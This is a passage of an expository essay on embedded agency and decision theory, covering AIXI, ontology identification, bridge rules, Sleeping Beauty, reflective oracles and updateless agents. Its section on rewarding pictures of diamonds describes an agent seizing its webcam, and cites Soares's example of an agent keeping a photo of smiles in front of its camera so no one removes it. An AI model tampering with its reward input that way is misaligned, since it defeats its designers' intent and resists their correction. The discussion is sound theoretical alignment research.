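If AIXI doesn't identify with the formula that controls the robot, it will have trouble interpreting the word "you" in the host's explanation, along with most of the other words. The host might type, "The predictor put a million dollars in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box." To face the problem the host means, AIXI needs programs containing things that correspond to the predictor, the box, the money and AIXI itself. A theorist who writes the problem into AIXI's model has to find the same things there.

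### The diamond maximiser

Ontology identification is the task of finding objects and values in a model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, explains it with an agent that has unlimited computing power and wants to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal is deliberately easy to define, so that any remaining difficulty comes from the agent's model and not from a dispute about what diamond is.

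To turn AIXI into a diamond maximiser, the theorist has to replace its reward with the amount of diamond each program predicts. But only a program's output has a fixed meaning, because it must match the signal from AIXI's webcam.

Suppose the camera points at a tray, and a machine adds a diamond to the tray whenever AIXI pulls a lever. Three programs might predict the pictures equally well:

- Atoms keeps a list of atoms, with carbon as type 6, and records which atoms each one is bonded to.
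- Counter keeps a single number, adds 1 to it after every pull, and draws that many diamonds.
- Album stores a series of pictures and shows the next one after every pull.

A rule that counts the type-6 atoms with bonds to four other type-6 atoms works for Atoms, but finds no diamond in Counter. A rule that reads Counter's number doesn't work for Album, which has no such number. Somebody who had studied all three programs could write a rule for each, but couldn't do this for the infinitely many programs AIXI considers.

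In a more extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict the camera's signal by simulating a whole universe, finding a civilisation that evolves there, and giving its members a reason to predict the signal. To determine how much diamond there is around AIXI, a rule would have to find the civilisation and decode its members' thoughts, which would work only if they had a concept of diamond and had already worked out the amount.

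Some programs contain nothing that corresponds to the thing named in the statement. If the machine puts glass copies on the tray and the camera can't distinguish them from diamonds, Counter still predicts every picture with exactly the same code. Any rule that uses only the code must therefore give the same amount of diamond whether the tray holds diamonds or glass. The opaque box can also be missing, since Follows-choice can compute the payout directly from AIXI's action without storing anything that corresponds to money in a box.

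If the theorist rewarded AIXI for pictures of diamonds instead of looking inside the programs, AIXI would do best by building something that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes the same point about an agent that is rewarded when smiling faces appear on its video input. The agent could put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and make sure that nobody removes it. Soares argues that such an agent does what its designers intended only if that is the easiest way to get the rewarded input, and that designers can't foresee all the easier ways. In one experiment he cites, an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillating circuit found a circuit that worked as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

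### A universe of simple atoms

Another solution is to allow only programs that the theorist can read. Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of atoms as physicists pictured them around 1900. Every program has the same format as Atoms, so one rule counts the diamond in all of them. The theorist also specifies where the agent is. Each simulated universe contains exactly one hypercomputer, a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer, and a known function converts the simulated light reaching its webcam into percepts.

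In our universe, this agent would have trouble explaining the results of quantum experiments. It couldn't conclude that its physics is wrong, because all its programs use that physics. The simplest program that still fits describes a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that imaginary computer. Arbital's article doesn't predict what the agent would actually do.

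One could equally say that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms. The expected value of an action a is

EV(a) = Σ P(h) × V(h, a), with the sum over all hypotheses h

A hypothesis h can't affect the agent's choice if P(h) is zero or if V(h, a) is the same for every action a, because h then adds the same amount to every action's expected value. An agent that rules out quantum universes therefore behaves the same as one that is indifferent to what happens in them.

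When physicists discovered the nucleus, people kept wanting diamonds and decided that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that no formula for it is known, not even a tentative one. Part of the difficulty is that some questions can be stated in the new ontology but not in the old one. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal set before neutrons were discovered doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. The same kind of question arises in nshepperd's program for Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box stay undetermined until AIXI acts. It is unclear whether the predictor has "already filled" that box, because nobody had such a box in mind when they chose those words.

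Such trouble is more likely to come from a change in how the agent represents things than from a discovery in physics. A practical agent would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings, and about atoms only when doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learnt anything new about what they consist of, and a rule written for the old representation would then stop working.

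A compromise between AIXI's programs and AIXI-atomic's is a general but readable format. Arbital suggests dynamic Bayesian networks as an unrealistic first example. These are causal graphs whose variables change over time, and they can represent a very wide range of processes. Unlike an arbitrary program, a network explicitly represents what caused a picture of a diamond. The theorist could search it for things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, and repeat the search whenever the agent revised its model. But the network might have no natural way to represent the world except by simulating some other program, and the diamonds would again be hidden inside that program.

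### A value for every program

The theorist could also leave AIXI's programs as they are and give each program q its own value function, u_q. This function assigns a value to everything that happens when q runs, including events that never reach the camera. AIXI would then choose the action with the highest average of these values, weighting each program by its share. The agent would already have a value function for whichever program turned out to be right.

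This doesn't allow the agent to make any choices that it couldn't make with a single value function over histories. Suppose that after a history h, in which the camera shows ten diamonds, a program with real diamonds has a share of 0.8 and a program with a screen in front of the camera has a share of 0.2. The first assigns the value 10 to this history and the second assigns it 0. A single function with

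U(h) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

leads to the same decisions. But to write U down, the theorist would need AIXI's shares for every history, which no computer can calculate exactly. It is easier to specify what each program's events are worth and let AIXI work out the shares.

The separate functions also let the theorist assign different values to programs that no percept can distinguish. A full box with a trapdoor and an empty box with a chute may give AIXI the same percepts whatever it does, but u_q can still assign a higher value to one than to the other. The theorist has to attach these values to the programs themselves, because if the hypotheses are only probabilities of percepts, the two boxes are a single hypothesis.

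Programs that stop need values as well, and these can reverse AIXI's choice. Take Full-or-stop and Empty-or-stop, which produce no further output if AIXI acts against the forecast. With a share of 0.5 each, they made AIXI take one box, because a history that stops contributes nothing in Hutter's equation. The theorist might instead decide that a history that stops is worth whatever the player would have received in Newcomb's problem. Then

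EV(one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

EV(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

and AIXI takes both boxes. No percept could show that either way of valuing the missing part of the history is mistaken.

The main weakness of the proposal is that it assumes somebody has already supplied u_q for every program. To say how much diamond there is when Album runs, or when the program with the civilisation runs, the theorist has to interpret the program, and nobody knew how to do that in general.

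Even if somebody could do this, AIXI might have no correct model of the world. Its programs are all computable, and the real world may be at least as complex as the agent, if only because it contains the agent. AIXI would still predict its percepts as well as any computable method could, apart from a limited number of errors, because some of its programs are good approximations. But it selects these approximations for how well they predict percepts, which doesn't guarantee that they are accurate about diamonds, as they need to be.

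For example, half of the agent's diamonds might be in a vault that its camera never shows. One program simulates only what the camera can see, and another also simulates the vault. If leaving out the vault makes the first program 20 bits shorter, that program has about a million times the weight of the second, and AIXI will give almost no weight to whether anyone robs the vault. The first program may well be the longer one, though, because the physical laws that explain the picture also apply behind the vault door, and leaving out the vault may take extra code. What AIXI values therefore depends on which program is shorter, which the camera's images don't affect.

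### Learning what the words refer to

Human players learnt the word "box" from examples, so nobody needs to locate boxes in their brains. A similar method might work for an agent with a readable model. The theorist could show it many pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused them. But a picture has many causes, including the lamp, the photographer and the camera. Arbital also describes a stranger difficulty, which it credits to Paul Christiano. An agent advanced enough to think about distant superintelligences may realise that one of them could be simulating many agents with exactly its experiences. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever the superintelligence chose.

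If several candidates remain, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but to do that it has to know what a programmer is. If it was told to consult certain beings made of carbon atoms and its revised model contains only quantum fields, it may not be able to identify them.

A commenter on Arbital's article thinks this worry comes from choosing the wrong kind of method. The agent must have learnt what a programmer is from its percepts in the first place, and whatever mechanism it used should work again after a change in its physics. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would simply change along with its other beliefs. The commenter thinks the diamond example is so simple that it tempts people to specify a world model by hand and mark the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees is hopeless for realistic goals. (The commenter does accept that it is hard to get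 an agent to care about things in the real world, but finds this a strange way to describe the difficulty.)

The objection is a good one against AIXI-atomic, because a player who has learnt about quarks can still find the opaque box without a formula for it. It is a weaker argument for stating problems through observations, because examples can't settle whether "a correct forecast" refers to the work of a predictor or of a trapdoor. A human listener probably already prefers the first reading, but a designer would have to give the agent that preference, which again means writing something into its model.

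### Bridge rules

Finding the agent is a separate task from finding the box. A program might simulate a room with two robots, where the red robot's camera faces a lit lamp and the blue robot's camera faces an unlit one. A complete physical description of the room includes both cameras, but it doesn't determine whether the agent's next percept will be light or dark. Determining that also requires a bridge rule, which links a description of the world to the inputs an agent within it receives. Here the rule could be "my percepts are the signals from the blue robot's camera".

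AIXI has only one bridge rule, which is fixed: AIXI receives a symbol exactly when the program prints it. A program that simulates the room therefore needs extra code to select a camera and print its signal, which makes the program longer. For instance, picking one camera out of a million takes about 20 bits. But AIXI can learn which camera is right. If its next percept is dark, it discards the program that prints the red camera's signal. It can learn in the same way which robot's arm moves when it acts.

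However well AIXI knows the circuits in the blue robot's head, it can't learn that its own calculations take place there. Critics of AIXI illustrate this with the example of AIXI dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it, which would end its percepts. A program that predicts this needs an instruction to stop, and as with Full-or-stop, no earlier percept can make up for the extra length. AIXI may therefore expect to keep receiving percepts after the anvil has crushed the computer.

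Defenders reply that, for AIXI, the end of all percepts is no different from an endless black picture with the lowest possible reward, which some of its programs predict. No learner has experience of its own death, and people avoid it partly because of innate fears and partly because they have seen what happens to others. The defenders also argue that AIXI can account for changes in its hardware, because a robot rewired after cycle 718 so that the command for the left arm moves the right one is just another computable environment.

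This is a fair reply for damage to cameras and arms, which AIXI can treat as changes in its surroundings. It doesn't help with the sentence "the predictor examined you". AIXI can find the robot that the predictor examined and may conclude that the robot's circuits determined the forecast. But in its model, those circuits don't determine its action, which comes from outside the program. The word "you" refers to a single thing that both the forecast and the player's choice depend on, and AIXI's links to the robot through the camera and arm don't make the robot that thing.

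Soares describes a simpler game in which this matters. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can solve a very demanding computational problem to break the box open and take all ten. The agent's temperature depends on how much it computes, and the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. So the agent receives 1 or 10 if it stays cool and 0 if it overheats. No environment in Hutter's framework corresponds to this game. Even an environment that responded to the agent's policy wouldn't be enough, because two agents with the same policy can get different results if one finds the solution with an efficient method and the other heats up while trying every possibility.

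### Induction from inside the environment

Soares asks what it would take to state precisely the prediction problem that such an agent faces. His model is the problem that Solomonoff's predictor solves. An environment M is a program that outputs one bit per turn, and before each bit Mₜ the agent A gives a probability Aₜ that it will be 1. The agent's score in M is

S(A, M) = Σ [Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ)], with the sum over all turns t

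If the agent gives a probability of 0.9 that the bit is 1, it scores −0.11 when the bit is 1 and −2.30 when it is 0 (with natural logarithms), so confident mistakes lower the score heavily. Its overall score is the sum of S(A, M) over all environments M, with each term multiplied by 2^(−length of M).

Setting this problem requires deciding which environments count, how to score the agent in each, and how much weight each gets. All three decisions become difficult when the agent is part of the environment. Most programs don't contain the agent, so testing it on them would be odd. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The environments should also include the real world, whatever its physics. Soares notes that current physics seems computable to any desired precision, but scientists of earlier centuries would have said the world was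 Newtonian.

The scoring rule fails in a different way. An agent that can act on its surroundings could cover its own camera, predict darkness with a probability of 0.999, and lose only 0.001 per turn, which makes it an excellent predictor by Solomonoff's rule. It is also unclear whether an agent should get credit for building a new sensor, which gives it more to predict. The weights should favour simple worlds, but one can't measure the simplicity of "possible realities" before deciding what they are. Soares adds that the agent must reason about a world too large for it to compute, since the world includes the agent.

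He poses these as open questions. Until someone answers them, a theorist has no general format for writing "you are this part of the world" and must specify it case by case, as in AIXI-atomic.

### Doing without bridge rules

Another problem with bridge rules is that the correct rule might change when part of the agent is destroyed, a possibility raised by a reader of Bensinger's post *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014). The agent would then need a rule that covers cases it has never been in. The post mentions a more radical option, updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Wei Dai. An agent that follows UDT chooses a whole policy according to what would happen in the worlds it cares about if it followed that policy, and it doesn't revise its hypotheses when it observes something. Bensinger writes that this removes the need for bridge hypotheses, though he didn't understand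 UDT well enough to say whether it solved the underlying problem.

Slepnev's proof-searching agent shows how this could work. His world program refers to agent() by name. Suppose the program is instead a long simulation of physics that never mentions agent(), but in which a robot's circuits, and perhaps also a predictor's computer, carry out the same computation as the agent. The agent can still look for proofs of statements such as "if agent() returns 1, the world is worth 1,000,000". Any such proof has to account for every place where the outcome depends on that computation, so it covers both the robot and the predictor without anyone having to specify that the robot is "me".

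Critics accept that this may solve part of the problem, but they doubt that it solves all of it. A policy assigns actions to observations in a particular format, and a robot in the simulated world may receive the same observations in another format, for instance with every bit inverted. The agent would have to recognise that choosing a policy amounts to choosing its translation into the other format. It should be able to in principle, but the part of the agent that would do this reasoning doesn't exist yet. New sensors add another difficulty, because the old policy has no entries for their signals. One could say that the agent replaces itself with a successor that uses the new format, but that would require a theory of how an agent can trust its successors.

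The agent also needs a prior over possible worlds, a way to reason about them without simulating every atom, and a way to judge how valuable each one is. UDT may find the agent in a simulation of physics, but it doesn't identify which parts of the simulation are diamonds.

### Sleeping Beauty

A statement can be complete and true without determining which observer it addresses. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

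Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake up whatever happened. Others answer 1/3, because only a third of all wakings follow heads. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, about 500 wakings will follow heads and 1,000 will follow tails.

It helps to write down what the probabilities are about. If the possible cases are runs of the experiment, there are two of them, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2. "Today is Monday" is not an event in this space, because after tails Beauty is awake on both days of the same run. If the cases are wakings, there are three: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday. Their probabilities depend on how one imagines picking a waking:

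| How to pick a waking | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all wakings in many runs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First a run at random, then a waking within it | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both rows are correct, but nobody in the story picks a waking, so the description from outside doesn't favour either of them.

A bet shows what depends on this. At every waking, the experimenters offer Beauty a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses $60 after heads, and after tails she buys two tickets and gains 2 × $40 = $80. Her average gain per run is

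0.5 × (−$60) + 0.5 × $80 = $10

so she should buy. It seems to follow that 1/3 is the right probability for heads, since a ticket is then worth 2/3 × $100 = $66.67, while with a probability of 1/2 it is worth only $50.

But a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2 can reason differently. She is in the same situation at both wakings, so if she buys now, she also buys at the other waking. An evidential reasoner counts both tickets, while a causal reasoner counts only the one she is buying now. The highest price each is willing to pay is

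| Probability of heads | Tickets she counts after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | one | $50.00 |
| 1/2 | both | $66.67 |
| 1/3 | one | $66.67 |
| 1/3 | both | $80.00 |

Buying breaks even over many runs at $66.67, and two of the four combinations give that price. A Beauty who combines 1/3 with counting both tickets would pay $75 and lose an average of $12.50 per run. The bet tests a probability only together with a decision theory, so it doesn't show which probability is right.

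The break-even price also depends on Beauty's values and on the rules of the bet. It drops to $50 if the experimenters honour only one ticket per run. It is also $50 if they honour both but Beauty cares about how well her average day in the experiment goes, because after tails she gains the same amount on each of the two days. The usual story includes no bet and no values, so it isn't a decision problem until somebody adds them. Two people who add different ones can disagree about the best action even if they agree about the coin.

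AIXI, as defined, can't be in Beauty's position. It chooses based on its complete history, so on Tuesday it would remember Monday. The experimenters could delete Monday's percepts from the history, but AIXI is defined for a history that contains every percept so far.

An updateless agent can have the bet as a world program, with agent() returning 1 for buying a ticket and 0 for declining:

```
def world():
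    heads = -60 * agent()
    tails = 2 * 40 * agent()
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

The program returns 10 if the agent buys and 0 if it declines, so the agent buys. The agent never has to work out which day it is or what probability to give to heads on waking. If the experimenters honour only one ticket per run, the theorist has to delete the 2, and the agent then declines because buying would return −10.

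## Agents whose models can contain themselves

The updateless agent in the Sleeping Beauty bet can reason about a program that calls it by name. AIXI can't, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable programs, and because those programs always take its action as an input. Researchers have designed several agents that overcome one or both of these limits. The designs differ in what somebody has to write into them before they can face Newcomb's problem, and not all of them take only one box.

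### Reflective oracles

A program that can get a prediction of its own output can do the opposite. Suppose a program called Contrary, which outputs either "one" or "two", first queries whether it is more likely than not to output "one". It then outputs "two" if the answer is yes and "one" if the answer is no, so any fixed answer is wrong. Arguments like this show that ordinary programs can't always predict one another.

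Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way around this. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can put questions to, and theirs answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. In the version that Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use, a question has the form "given input x, does program T output this symbol with probability above p?" The oracle follows three rules:

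- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

The oracle's answers about Contrary are consistent only if it answers yes half the time. Contrary then outputs "one" with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows either answer. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, Contrary would output "one" only 40% of the time, and the second rule would require the answer to be no every time.

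The oracle still hasn't forecast what Contrary does, because Contrary does the opposite of whichever answer it hears. The oracle is right about Contrary's probabilities, and a predictor that relies on the oracle can't know more than the probabilities when a player randomises.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program outputs "one" with probability 0.3, "two" with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. It might treat the program as outputting "one" with probability 0.4 and "two" with probability 0.6.

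With two agents, the random answers take the place of a coin. In matching pennies, Even and Odd each show heads or tails. Even wins 1 if the coins match, and Odd wins 1 if they differ. Let p be the probability that Even shows heads and q the probability that Odd does. Even expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails. To compare two actions, an agent of the kind Wyeth and colleagues describe constructs a program that outputs "heads" with probability

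½ × (1 + value of heads − value of tails)

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. For Even the formula gives q, and for Odd it gives 1 − p.

If q were above 1/2, Even would always show heads. Odd's number would then be 0, so Odd would always show tails, making q 0, which contradicts the assumption. If q were below 1/2, Even would always show tails and Odd would always show heads, making q 1, which is also a contradiction. So p and q are both 1/2. Both agents are indifferent, and the oracle breaks each tie at random, even though neither agent's program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

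No computer can run such an oracle exactly. But Wyeth and colleagues show that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, by revising its estimates until they settle, though it can never confirm that they have.

### The grain of truth problem

An agent that learns by Bayes' rule can learn to predict the other players in a game if its prior gives some probability to the strategies they actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the other players' strategies. The class of strategies that the players consider possible must therefore include the best strategies for players with those beliefs.

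Small classes with this property are easy to find. One such class, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, has a strategy for each round t: cooperate until round t or until either player defects, then defect forever. If a player believes that the opponent uses a strategy from this class, the best response is also in the class. But the class is no use against an opponent who forgives a defection.

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs that assign probability to every strategy in the class. They prove that in a repeated game with known rules, Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by switching strategy. Their other main result is about players who use Thompson sampling,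 because a Bayesian player in an unknown game may never explore. A player using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then picks again. If the players in an unknown game do this, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response tends to 1, even if they didn't know at first that there were other players.

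Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. One concerns matching pennies with a small random number added to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this theorem because their class of games cannot include arbitrary real numbers, and because the way the oracle completes programs that never stop can make ties exact.

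However, the players must all use the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for people, though they speculate that it might suit people who share a culture.

### An AIXI that can contain its predictor

If AIXI and the programs in its model can both consult a reflective oracle, one of those programs can contain the predictor that ordinary AIXI's model leaves out. This predictor, Omega, has the agent's program and asks the oracle whether that program takes one box with probability above 1/2. If the answer is yes, Omega fills the opaque box. A theorist can give the agent this environment directly. The agent can also learn it, since its prior gives the environment some weight, but it may again lack evidence about one-boxing if it never takes one box.

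Under the definitions in the grain of truth paper, a player's environment is a fixed rule that turns actions into percepts and doesn't depend on the player's own strategy. Once the oracle's answers are given, the forecast is a fact about the environment. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, as in Always-full and Always-empty, so the agent takes both. The oracle answers no to Omega's question, the box is empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

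This is all consistent, and Omega predicts the agent correctly for the right reason. The agent still reasons as CDT does, because it compares its two actions while holding the forecast fixed. But it could also ask the oracle Omega's question and learn that the box is empty, like the philosophy student who knew what Cassandra had predicted. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes too. AIXI was too complex for its own model, and the oracle removes that obstacle, but one can still doubt that the result is Newcomb's problem.

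### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a "universe" that predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent conditions on its actions, as joint AIXI does. Joint AIXI's hypotheses leave out its own behaviour, which is uncomputable, and this omission allowed Wyeth and Hutter to prove that its predictions can fail. The paper's framework uses reflective oracles to restore the grain of truth, meaning that the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses.

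The paper is mainly about agents that resemble each other. They may share an origin, like two copies of one AI model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. A prior that favours short programs gives more weight to universes containing such agents. If it takes 100 bits to describe an agent, a program for a universe that writes out two copies separately needs about 200 bits. A program that writes the agent once and runs it twice might need only 110, which would give it 2^90 times the weight. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

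An invented example shows what an agent could do with this information. It plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent thinks its partner is either a copy of itself or a device that tosses a coin, and gives the copy probability s. Against a copy, cooperating is worth 2 more than defecting. Against the coin, it is worth 1 less. The difference is

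2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1

so the agent cooperates if s is above 1/3.

Suppose the copy hypothesis is 10 bits longer, and the players have already played another game in which the agent had reasons to vary its moves. Each time the partner's move matched the agent's, the odds in favour of a copy doubled. After 8 matching moves s is 1/5 and the agent defects, but after 10 it is 1/2 and the agent cooperates. If the agent had made the same move every time, the hypothesis that the partner always makes that move would explain the record just as well. The theorem about information guarantees only some connection between the agent and its surroundings, and the agent cooperates only if that connection is fairly strong.

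The paper's main result about behaviour is a proof that self-predicting agents with a grain of truth end up close to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with other agents' choices. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium, which uses the real similarities between the agents instead of their beliefs about those similarities.

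In Newcomb's problem, a self-predicting agent that has seen the demonstration with a thousand other players can infer that Omega probably predicts it too, whereas the same evidence favoured two-boxing for AIXI. AIXI's action came from outside the program and the other players' actions came from inside, so the rule "the contents match whatever the player goes on to do" needed a special instruction to cover AIXI. In a universe, every player's action comes from inside. The rule "Omega runs the player's program early and fills the box accordingly" therefore covers the agent without any exception, and the hypothesis that Omega can't predict this particular player needs extra code instead. Conditional on the agent taking one box, the opaque box is then very probably full, so the agent takes one box.

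The agent has to leave its own choice sufficiently open, though. Suppose it has become almost certain that it takes both boxes. It gives a probability of one in a million to taking one box because of a hardware fault, which Omega wouldn't foresee, and one in ten billion to taking one box because its program says so, which Omega would. Then

P(full | one box) ≈ 10^(−10) / 10^(−6) = 0.0001

and one-boxing is worth about $100, compared with $1,000 for taking both. The agent takes both, its belief about itself is correct, and it never collects the evidence that would change its mind. This is the trouble with the left path and the cosmic ray again. A subjective equilibrium allows it, since the agent does what is best by its own lights.

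### Planning one step at a time

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, independently arrived at a similar agent, which he calls "AEDT w.r.t. rOSI" (action-evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction). The agent has a single prior over whole histories of actions and percepts. It calculates the expected total reward given each possible next action and takes the action with the highest expected total. It predicts its later actions the same way it predicts events in its environment, rather than planning them. In a comment on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Wyeth notes that the paper also studies this agent, along with its own construction, which he places halfway between his prior and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved them.

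Predicting its later actions is an advantage when the agent may lose control of them. One example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory. AIXI would keep going back into such a room with the plan to behave properly this time. Wyeth's agent would learn that it misbehaves there, and could stay out. (He thinks less of Soares's game with the thermometer. An agent that controls which computations its hardware runs will, in his view, learn from experience what heats it up.)

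The same feature can make the agent timid. In an example called "sink or swim", the agent stands on one island and wants to be on another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. Say that staying is worth 5, arriving 10 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 0.4, jumping is worth 4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned both steps would jump, but Wyeth points out that it would also assume it controls its later actions, as the robot does when it goes back into the radiation.

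He tried to prove that the agent behaves almost optimally if it trusts itself enough. He withdrew the proof in a note added to the post, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Wyeth also observes that, with a reflective oracle, the prediction "given that I take one box, the box is full" is itself one of the environments that Self-AIXI considers. This bears on the choice between CDT and EDT, because Self-AIXI keeps separate hypotheses about its policy and its environment and so seemed unable to treat an action as evidence about the boxes. Wyeth shows that the probabilities the two agents give to any history never differ by more than a constant factor, and he regards the remaining difference as a matter of initial bias. A constant factor hardly matters over a long life, but it can matter to a player who faces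 the two boxes only once. With these prizes, an environment with a weight of 0.1% can determine the agent's choice.

A theorist could state Newcomb's problem to Wyeth's agent by raising the weight of histories in which forecasts match choices, or by showing the agent enough of them. The agent would take one box under the same conditions as the other self-predicting agent. If it read its own source code, it might become almost sure of its choice. Its prior never gives a finite history probability zero, so it would never divide by zero, but Wyeth leaves open what happens as the probability of an action gets very small. Games against copies are also an open question. Several sets of oracle answers may be consistent, some leading to cooperation and some not, and Wyeth suggests that one would want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

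### Choosing a whole policy

An updateless version of AIXI would avoid the problem of conditioning on an improbable action, because it compares policies. In one attempt to define it, every environment can question the policy: it supplies a string of observations and gets back the action that the policy takes after them. Omega asks what the policy does in front of the closed box and fills the box accordingly. Later the environment asks again to find out what the player does. A policy that takes one box with probability q earns

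q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

on average, so the best policy is to take one box every time. The designer has to supply the prior over environments, and the agent then chooses well without needing to recognise which part of the environment it is.

A policy that randomises can do badly when an environment asks it the same question twice. Suppose the environment pays 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1. In ordinary game theory, a player who is indifferent between two actions loses nothing by tossing a coin. Here each question triggers a new toss, so a policy that answers left with probability q earns q² + (1 − q)² on average, which is only 1/2 when q is 1/2. A reflective oracle can produce the q = 1/2 policy, because if the other answer is left half the time, both actions have the same expected payoff and the oracle may break the tie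 either way.

It is better to toss all the coins first, which produces a deterministic policy, and then use that policy to answer every query. But there are infinitely many possible observation strings, so writing down the policy would generally take infinitely many bits. The environment could instead record each answer and repeat it on request. This fails if the environment makes infinitely many queries without finishing its turn, because the oracle still supplies the next percept but doesn't supply the record of answers. Another option is to look for a new kind of oracle that draws a complete set of answers at once. The fixed-point argument that proves reflective oracles exist doesn't extend to this kind in any straightforward way, though it works for finitely many players with finitely many moves.

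Even without randomness, finding the best policy can be hard. The problem is like a game in which each observation string has its own player, who chooses the action for that string, and all the players share one payoff. Suppose a policy answers each of two strings with "stag" or "rabbit", and the agent earns 10 for two stags, 2 for two rabbits and 1 for one of each. If the policy starts with two rabbits, changing either answer lowers the payoff from 2 to 1, so an agent that improves its policy one entry at a time stays at two rabbits.

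Wyeth (2025), in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, objects to the goal itself. In his example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it offers the agent $10. On heads it pays the agent $1,000 only if the agent would have refused the $10. If h is the prior probability of heads, refusing is worth h × $1,000 and accepting is worth (1 − h) × $10, so refusing is better whenever h is above 1/101, or about 1%. An updateless agent with h = 1/2 therefore refuses the $10 even after seeing the coin land tails, for the sake of a payment it could have received only if the coin had landed heads.

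An agent that expected such an offer would want to commit to refusing it, and people who favour updateless agents ask why we shouldn't build it that way from the start. Wyeth replies that an agent has reason to stop updating from now on, but not to ignore what it already knows. An updateless agent that starts with a prior over all computable universes would accept losses to gain benefits in universes that its designers know aren't real, and no evidence would change this, because it never updates its prior. Wyeth also asks what such an agent should do if the predictor demands $10 instead of offering it, and keeps coming back with the same coin toss.

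He recommends building agents that update at least until they know as much as their designers. For instance, a designer who has already seen tails could give the agent a prior in which heads has a probability below 1%, and the agent would accept the $10. Until then, the designers could prevent the agent from modifying itself, or make it cautious about doing so. Wyeth worries less than Soares about agents being unable to commit, since he thinks the real world contains essentially no problems like Newcomb's.

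His objection applies especially to problems stated through observations. If a host convinces an ordinary agent that the coin landed tails, heads is no longer part of the agent's problem. An updateless agent can receive the same message and still choose its answer for both worlds, using weights the designer fixed beforehand.

### Sets of probability distributions

An infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy with the best worst case, and each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. The true world only has to fit the constraints that define the set, so the agent can leave undetermined the parts of the world it can't model.

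Learning is awkward for such an agent because worst-case reasoning can make it abandon its own plans. Suppose a lamp will turn either red or green, with the probability of green being 0.1 under distribution A and 0.9 under distribution B. If the lamp turns red, the agent gets a reward of 0.5. If it turns green, the agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 0.4 and a risky one with a reward of 0 under A and 1 under B.

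| Plan for green | Average under A | Average under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Risky | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

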